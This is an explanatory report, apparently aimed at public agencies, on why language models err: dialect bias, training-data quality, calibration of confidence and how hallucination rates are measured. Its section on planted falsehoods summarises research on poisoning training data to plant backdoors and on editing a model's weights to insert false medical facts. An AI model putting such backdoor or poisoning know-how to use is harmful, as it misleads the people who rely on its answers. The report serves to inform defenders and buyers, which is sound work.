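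In one test, language models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, with a text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Because the cases were hypothetical and the models had little to go on but the style of the text, the results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in a case with a full file.

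Hofmann and colleagues repeated the tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors, to check whether a general prejudice against dialects or against untidy spelling could explain the pattern. They concluded that neither explained it adequately.

Newer models show the same bias in other tasks. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects (*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 2026). The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the same text was in African American English.

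| Question about the text or its writer | Change in "yes" answers, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and added the dialect's features systematically, so real writing may produce smaller gaps. The first row is also open to dispute, since a careful human reader might agree that informal English sounds less professional at work. That argument is much weaker for intelligence. The study confirms the bias in newer models but doesn't update the conviction figures, because its questions didn't cover verdicts.

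*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Three models rated each tweet from one to five on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when a model rated both tweets in a pair together than when it rated them separately, and naming the dialect made it worse. The effect of rating tweets together was less consistent in other versions of Meta's Llama model. If the effect holds up, a housing office that asks a model to rank two applicants' letters would get a more biased result than one that asks it to assess each letter alone.

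The source of the bias is less certain. Hofmann and colleagues blame web text, including parodies of the dialect, but they did not test this by training a model without such text. Post-training, a later stage, also contributes. Developers often use a reward model at this stage to score answers, and the language model learns from the scores. Yang found that reward models penalised reasoning written in African American English in some tasks, though the penalty varied with the task and the model.

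An agency that tests for bias only by swapping names could miss bias against a dialect. In Törnberg's experiment with names, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names when their biographies were identical. The same models marked down a text for its dialect, but an auditor who tested only names would conclude that the tool favours minority applicants.

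### Planted falsehoods

Anyone can publish a web page, so someone could write pages to influence a future model, which researchers call data poisoning. Many assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker would need nearly the same number of documents to poison models trained on very different amounts of data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so an attacker would have needed about 43 times as many documents for it if success depended on the percentage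 of the data that was poisoned.

The experiments tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue in the prompt. A false belief about a medicine or a benefit rule may be harder to plant, because accurate pages on the same subject contradict it, whereas ordinary text seldom contains a backdoor's cue. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. The researchers controlled the training data, so their result doesn't show how easily an outsider could get documents past a developer's filters.

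Someone with access to a finished model can plant falsehoods in it without changing the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted incorrect biomedical facts into a model by altering 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such facts. The model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

A buyer who tests a model on a few hundred general medical questions would probably not notice such a change. Public bodies that run freely downloadable models, as the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) does, therefore need to know that their copy is the one the developer released, and a good test score can't establish that. None of these experiments shows that anyone has planted falsehoods in a model that a government uses.

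### Model-written text in the training data

Language models now write a growing share of the web, and later models learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that repeating this cycle ruins the models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to a progressive loss of information about the original data.

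When models train on the output of earlier models, rare cases can disappear by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a rare condition, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them mentions the condition. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, neither it nor any later model in the chain can learn about the condition. Common conditions almost always survive each round, so the output becomes more uniform even if no model makes a mistake. Real models also make mistakes and pass them on.

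Model collapse depends on each generation of text replacing the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added model-written text to it, and the models no longer collapsed. In the example, the documents about the rare condition would stay in the collection, although their share would shrink as model-written text was added. The web works more like this than like total replacement, since old pages usually remain available.

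*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that, even when collapse is avoided, a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and model-written text ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left open what happens when people filter the model-written text before training on it, as they often do in practice.

The danger may be greater inside an agency than on the open web. A benefits office might train a summariser on its caseworkers' old summaries, then retrain it every year on that year's summaries, most of which the tool wrote. If the office also deleted the old files under its retention rules, it would repeat the replacement experiment on a small collection. Unusual cases like Lima's, which combines a spinal condition with a few hours of bookkeeping, would disappear first.

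### How much of the error comes from the data

Measuring the effect of data quality requires changing the data while keeping the model the same. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with their invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text described people the model was supposed to learn about. The rest was junk, mostly biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The table compares how much the model stored about the first group.

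| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful information stored (no junk, 100 appearances = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Random junk | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| Random junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Random junk | 600 | about 2/3 |
| Random junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Highly repetitive junk | 100 | 1 |
| Random junk, with a label on the useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Random junk, with a label on the useful text | 300 | 1 |

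The useful facts appeared equally often in the training data for the first two rows, so the junk alone accounts for the loss of up to 95%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of junk. Repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Adding a special mark to the start of each useful text, comparable to the name of a reputable website, undid much of the damage. The model learned to prioritize marked text without being told what the mark meant.

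These figures measure how much knowledge a model loses, not how often it makes false statements. The junk was useless, but none of it contradicted the useful facts. A model that has lost 95% of what it could have known might guess and make errors, or it might decline to answer. Developers also filter their text, so no commercial model trains on a mixture quite like this one.

Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a fact's coverage in the training data matters but leaves many errors unexplained. BLOOM's error rate on trivia fell from 75% with ten relevant documents to somewhat below 45% with 10,000. Some of the remaining errors on well-documented facts may be due to the scoring, which required the answer to match the reference exactly, and BLOOM was a weaker model than today's.

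These experiments support the claim that worse data makes the same model less accurate, but they don't show what share of a working chatbot's errors comes from its data. Measuring that share would require retraining the chatbot on corrected text and repeating its post-training, which would be very expensive. An agency that finds a wrong figure in a summary can run a cheaper test by giving the model the current rule and asking again. If the figure is now right, missing or outdated knowledge probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, the training data may have little to do with it.

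### Limits of "garbage in, garbage out"

Programmers use the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to mean that faulty input produces faulty output. The connection is looser for language models, because post-training can suppress something that is common in the training text.

The web, for example, is full of open hostility to African Americans, yet GPT-4 described them entirely in positive terms when Hofmann and colleagues asked about them directly. The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback, by scoring how favorable the adjectives each model associated with African Americans were, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt hinted at the group only through dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. Post-training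 had corrected the overt prejudice, which its designers thought to look for, but not the prejudice triggered by dialect.

Good text can also counteract bad text. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who gave models false stories that had received little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that whether anyone has published a correction matters, as well as how often a falsehood appears.

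A model can give a wrong answer even when its training text is correct. The models that Hu and colleagues tested made many of their errors on questions where they had already learned both facts needed for the answer, so cleaner training text would not have supplied any missing facts.

Cleaning training data can itself introduce faults. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, the filters developers use to improve training text remove African American English disproportionately often. A filter that discards text resembling poor English may remove some errors and insults, but it also removes ordinary writing by people whose statements a police force or benefits office will later use the model to summarise.

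## How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

A false statement does less harm if it is marked as doubtful. In the summary of Rosa Lima's file, the three errors read just like the correct statements. The benefits office could have its model give a numerical confidence for each statement, but the numbers would help only if they matched how often the model is right. Researchers call this match "calibration".

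### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. To test this, researchers can ask the model to rate its confidence in a set of statements, such as statements about Lima, and then check what share are true at each confidence level.

| Statement | Stated confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
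| She is 58 | 99% | Yes |
| She can walk to the shop | 97% | No |
| She has a spinal condition | 95% | Yes |
| She works as a bookkeeper | 93% | Yes |
| She works from home | 91% | Yes |
| She works a few hours a week | 80% | Yes |
| She earns more than the benefit allows | 75% | No |
| The benefit is her main income | 70% | Yes |
| The office has assessed her before | 45% | Yes |
| She takes no painkillers | 35% | No |

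To measure calibration, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here N is the total number of answers, n is the number in a group, and the sum runs over the groups. The five statements rated 90% or higher have an average confidence of 95%, and four of them are right, a gap of 15 percentage points. The next three average 75%, and two are right, a gap of about 8.3. The last two average 40%, and one is right, a gap of 10. The result is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 percentage points.

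The ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, here 78% − 70% = 8 points. It is smaller than the ECE because the model's confidence in the last two statements was lower than its accuracy on them.

A model can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help a caseworker find its errors. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 70% has an ECE of zero. Another measure, the AUROC, shows how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In Lima's table, the right answer has the higher score in 13 of the 21 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. A model with a low ECE can also make many errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a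 model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### Three things called confidence

A model's "confidence" can mean the probability it assigns to its words, the figure it outputs when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct, or how certain its wording sounds.

Researchers can read word probabilities directly from some models. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "true". People who read a model's answers don't normally see these probabilities, and developers of commercial models often restrict access to them. The proofs about hallucination also use word probabilities, but relate them to the training text rather than to how often answers are right.

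A model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Models do tend to state round figures, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers to one set of questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 61%. Fewer than 1% of word probabilities were multiples of 5%.

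*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that users don't usually ask a model for a confidence figure, so most readers have to judge its confidence by how sure its wording sounds. A model could write either "Lima takes no painkillers" or "the file does not seem to mention painkillers" with the same word probabilities.

The probability a model assigns to a particular wording can differ from its confidence in the claim. A model might express one claim as "takes no painkillers", "uses no pain relief" or "is not on pain medication", so each wording has a low probability even if the model rarely contradicts the claim. The probability can also be too high when a model reasons before answering. Michael and colleagues observe that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C is high however weak the reasoning was.

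A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the prompt presents it as the user's or the model's own. If a model rates its confidence in each of four multiple-choice options separately, the ratings should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals of 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the option as the user's answer, and 198% to 315% when it presented it as the model's own. These ranges cover all three kinds of confidence.

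There are two main hypotheses about why a model's prose sounds more certain than the probabilities behind it, and both could be true. One is that post-training rewards answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that sound certain, according to research reviewed in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

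### Early results and the effect of post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models' word probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Models could also learn to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, although these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

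OpenAI found that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model. The version with only pretraining and the version further trained on sample answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on people's preferences between answers was not. Unlike the other two kinds of training, preference training does not penalise probabilities that don't match the data. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models of every size.

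### Whether overconfidence has shrunk

Overconfidence has shrunk in some leading models, but it differs greatly between models and grows as the task gets harder. Three studies from 2026 compared stated confidence with results. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. Sánchez, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked newer models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. The models saw only the relevant documents in some runs and the whole folder in others. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems, estimate its chance of solving each one, and then try.

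| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets of questions | 11 older models | 88% | 79% |
| Guessing an age at death to within 1 year | 11 older models | 34% | 10% |
| Guessing an age at death to within 20 years | 11 older models | 81% | 92% |
| Questions on relevant documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% |
| Questions on relevant documents only | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
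| Questions on the whole folder | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 79% |
| Questions on the whole folder | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 81% |
| Unsolved mathematical problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The two rows on age at death show the effect of difficulty most clearly, because only the difficulty of the question changed. Like people, the models lowered their confidence for the harder version, but not nearly enough. On reading questions with the passage provided, all but the smallest of these models were underconfident, which is encouraging for summaries of short documents.

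Sánchez's test more closely resembles searching a case file. His automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the models were probably less overconfident than they appear in the table. The test is also small, at 41 questions, and Sánchez works for a company, Toryx. But the same grader marked both models, and only Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence much from answer to answer.

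*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) had two leading models estimate what police officers' accounts of road crashes showed, and compared 2,465 estimates with human judgements. One model's calibration error was about a quarter of a percentage point, and the other's was more than eight times as large. An agency therefore can't assume that one developer's model is well calibrated because another's is.

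The longest record of how calibration has changed over time comes from a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reported poor calibration in every model tested. In August 2025, the ten most accurate models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an average calibration error of 60. In a later edition, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, nine of the top ten models had a calibration figure. Their average error was 44, and the lowest was 20. The leaderboard squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so these numbers aren't comparable with an ECE.

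Much of this fall may come from better answers rather than better self-assessment. If a model always states 90% confidence, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 85 points when it is right 5% of the time and 45 points when it is right 45% of the time. Accuracy also started low because the exam's creators kept only questions that several models got wrong. Some of the official answers were wrong too. When researchers corrected them for *HLE-Verified* (2026), GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40 to 32, with no change to either model.

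*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of real progress. It tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 74.5% correctly and its successor, Opus 4.6, 76%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) halved from 14 points to 7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ECE of 34 points against 19. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 5 points.

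The study's main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. Someone who guessed every question at random and stated 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had higher, and therefore worse, scores than that, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 69% of the time.

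Reasoning has mixed effects on calibration. On the age-at-death questions, reasoning models had an average ECE of 4 points, compared with 15 for chat models. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident about climate science. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning raised their confidence in the wrong answer. A buyer who turns up the reasoning setting may get better answers but won't necessarily get better confidence scores.

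### How readers judge a model's certainty

Even a well-calibrated model helps an official only if its written answer conveys its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether this happens in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They showed people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

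Readers who saw the models' usual explanations thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' word probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about errors that the explanations left out. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than other readers.

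In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted answers less when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The extra text didn't help readers spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, a difference that chance could explain. A long, fluent explanation may therefore make a caseworker trust an answer more without helping her judge whether it is correct.

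Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that hedges when it should, by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the confidence implied by the model's word probabilities. Readers' confidence in the answers became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the correct one. Unlike these readers, a caseworker can check a doubtful answer against the file.

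The models in these experiments are old, and the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. The gap may be smaller with current models and ordinary questions. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how people read.

### Why a confident error costs more

Suppose a summary contains 20 statements, one of them wrong, and a caseworker has time to check four. If the model hedges four statements, including the wrong one, she will find the error by checking those four. If all 20 sound equally certain, she has only a one in five chance of finding it by checking four at random. She would have to check all 20 to be sure, and the summary would save her little time. A needless hedge on a correct statement gives her only one more statement to check.

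In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese describes how staff of DOGE, the American government's cost-cutting team, asked a language model which contracts of the veterans' health service were not "directly supporting patient care". The model answered with complete assurance, and its list of contracts to cancel apparently included some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the program later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." When every entry on a list sounds equally certain, a reviewer can't use the model's confidence to decide which entries to check first.

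### Using confidence scores to direct checks

ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that a system could use confidence scores to decide which answers to send to a person for review. This can work even if the scores are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of solving a set of mathematics problems, but its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70.

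Sánchez's figures can be used to test the idea on document searches. Suppose an office checks every answer with a stated confidence below 90% and accepts the rest.

| Model and documents | Answers to check | Errors the checks would cover | Errors the office would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 26 of 123 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, whole folder | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 |
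| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 0 of 123 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole folder | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 |

With Claude Fable 5, checking under a third of the answers would cover about 60% of the errors. That would save a meaningful amount of work, but one in nine of the accepted answers from the whole folder would still be wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule would miss nearly all the errors. A cut-off higher than 90% might do better, but the model scored so many answers near 98% that the scores barely distinguish them.

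Rescaling the scores wouldn't solve this. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a rescaling method that cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21% to 7%. But if an office replaced every 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol with 82%, the scores would be well calibrated and the caseworker would still not know which answers to check. An agency that wants to use the scores to target its checks should therefore ask its supplier for the AUROC on cases like its own, as well as the ECE. It should also watch for automation bias, since staff may stop reading answers with high scores.

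Even a good score reflects only the information the model has. In Lima's table the painkiller guess has the lowest score, so a caseworker who checked the lowest scores first would find that error first. The sentence about the shop has a score of 97% because the transcript supports it, and the model can't detect the transcription error. The old earnings limit could also get a high score if nearly all the training text agreed on that figure. The scores don't reveal omissions either. The summary leaves out the surgeon's letter, so there is no statement about it to rate.

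## How error rates are measured and where they stand

Confidence scores would help a caseworker find only some of the errors in a summary like Rosa Lima's, so the benefits office also needs to know how many errors to expect. Published figures differ widely. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Six days later, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, put the rate for the same model at 51% in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

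Neither figure need be a mistake. The two tests used different questions, and a rate also depends on what the tester divides by.

### One set of questions, three error rates

Suppose a benefits office asks two models the same 100 questions about benefit rules. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 30. Model B gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and declines to answer 8.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
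|---|---|---|
| Errors over all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Errors over attempted answers | 10/70 = 14% | 12/92 = 13% |
| Errors over questions not answered correctly | 10/40 = 25% | 12/20 = 60% |

Dividing the number of false answers by all questions shows how many false answers the office can expect for every 100 questions its staff ask. Dividing by attempted answers shows how likely it is that an answer a caseworker has received is wrong. Dividing by the questions the model failed to answer correctly shows how often it gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. Model A has the lower error rate on two of these measures and Model B on the other, so the supplier of either could truthfully advertise the lower rate.

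The measure in the bottom row can get worse when a model improves. If Model B's developers teach it the answers to the 8 questions it declined, it still makes the same 12 errors, but the rate rises from 60% to 100% because those 12 are now the only questions it doesn't get right.

Artificial Analysis calls this measure the hallucination rate, a name that has confused even specialists. On one of the company's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports both numbers but gives the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate.

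### Factual questions from memory

The simplest tests consist of short questions that a model must answer without documents or web search. SimpleQA, on which o4-mini often guessed, is an early example. OpenAI released it in 2024, when the company's GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions correctly.

Such tests soon become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay hard for years. Jackson, Keating and colleagues therefore built a harder test for Artificial Analysis, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Software drew its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. The researchers tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult enough. Low scores therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions,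 and they don't measure the error rate on everyday questions.

The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then compares each answer with a reference answer. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 is incorrect, while 25 is "partially correct", which counts as neither right nor wrong. Not counting a rounded answer as wrong is reasonable for coal but less so for benefits, where a rounded earnings limit could change who qualifies.

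The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

Grading can only be as accurate as the reference answers. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous or incorrect questions for the October 2026 revision of its test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also removed questions that had become too easy and cut the set to 3,000. A single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, now grades all the answers, including those from OpenAI's own models. The company uses three graders from different developers on one of its other tests to reduce favouritism. That risk is smaller here because comparing a short answer with a reference requires little subjective judgement.

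Another worry is that models may have learned published test questions during training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign so far that models have learned the published ones.

### Scores since 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the revised test, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. Subtracting the net score from the percentage right gives the percentage of questions it got wrong, about 12%. The same subtraction works for the older leaders in the table, whose scores come from Jackson and colleagues and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* as it stood when GPT-5.5 was new and again after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Because the published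 scores are rounded, the calculated rates could be off by a few points.

| Date of scores | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| 2026, before September | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
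| Late 2026, revised test | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

In about a year, the share of questions that the most accurate model got wrong fell from 39–49% to about 12%. The hallucination rate fell much less, so that rate alone does not show most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than any 2025 model in the table.

Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores on the revised test directly with older scores. But most models score lower on the revised version, so an easier test is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's result.

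Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on high. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different settings, and the lowest of these is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so it answers at most about 65% of the questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to no more than about 4 questions in 100, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2, but leaves at least a third without a full answer. Gemini would be better for an office whose staff can easily look up missing answers, and Fable 5.2 for one that needs more answers and can check them.

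GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, answers more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy is therefore 77% or below, and no open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had matched it by then. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often it guesses. Developers who tried the new models complained of more hallucinations, according to a report from China, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), but impressions from the first day of use are weak evidence.

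A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good. In the autumn of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, with only about a billion weights. A model of that size stores few facts, but it can get a low rate by declining nearly all the questions it would get wrong.

Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and later changed back. Its figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the set-up of the test. A variation that would be modest for a score of 60% is large for a rate of 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that OpenAI's technical document for the model didn't give the number of test items. Artificial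 Analysis also found that the newer model did better, with a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Summaries and answers based on documents

When a caseworker uses a model to summarise a file, it matters less which facts the model learned in training than whether the documents support the summary. To test this, researchers give a model a document, ask for a summary, and have a grader look for statements that the document doesn't support. The grader is usually another model, because people take a long time to check thousands of summaries against their sources.

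An error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per statement or per summary. Suppose each statement in a summary has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, and each summary contains 20 statements. About 18% of summaries (1 − 0.99^20) would contain at least one unsupported statement. Two suppliers could therefore advertise error rates of 1% and 18% for the same model.

Short summaries also have an advantage, since a model that copies out the first sentence of every document would make no errors at all.

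The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this type. In May 2026 it did not yet cover several current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to a blog post by the software vendor CodingFleet, *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026). A public body may therefore find no score for the model it is about to buy.

GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, comes closer to casework. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. That is about 46 pages per task, close to the length of an asylum interview transcript. Each answer has to meet about 13 criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra met all of them in 31% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%.

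Those results look worse than they are, because an answer that misses a single criterion fails even if the rest is correct. A model that had a 91% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about 29% of the time. Requiring every criterion to be met may still be the right measure for an official decision, because one missed fact can change the outcome.

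The grader in GDP.pdf is given the model's answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. It can detect that a required fact is missing, but an answer can still pass if the model invents something that none of the criteria mention. A faithfulness test catches such additions but misses omissions.

The MLCR-AA test tries to catch both omissions and contradictions. It has 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance assessors read. An answer passes only if at least two of three grading models find it complete and find nothing in it that contradicts the record. The answer "Lima takes no painkillers" would fail if the panel found her painkiller prescription. A made-up detail could still pass if nothing in the record contradicted it.

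### Long answers checked claim by claim

An official might ask a model for a briefing on conditions in a claimant's home district without attaching any documents. There is no single reference answer for such a briefing, so testers have a grading model split it into separate claims and look up each one, usually by searching the web. The error rate is the number of false or unsupported claims divided by the total.

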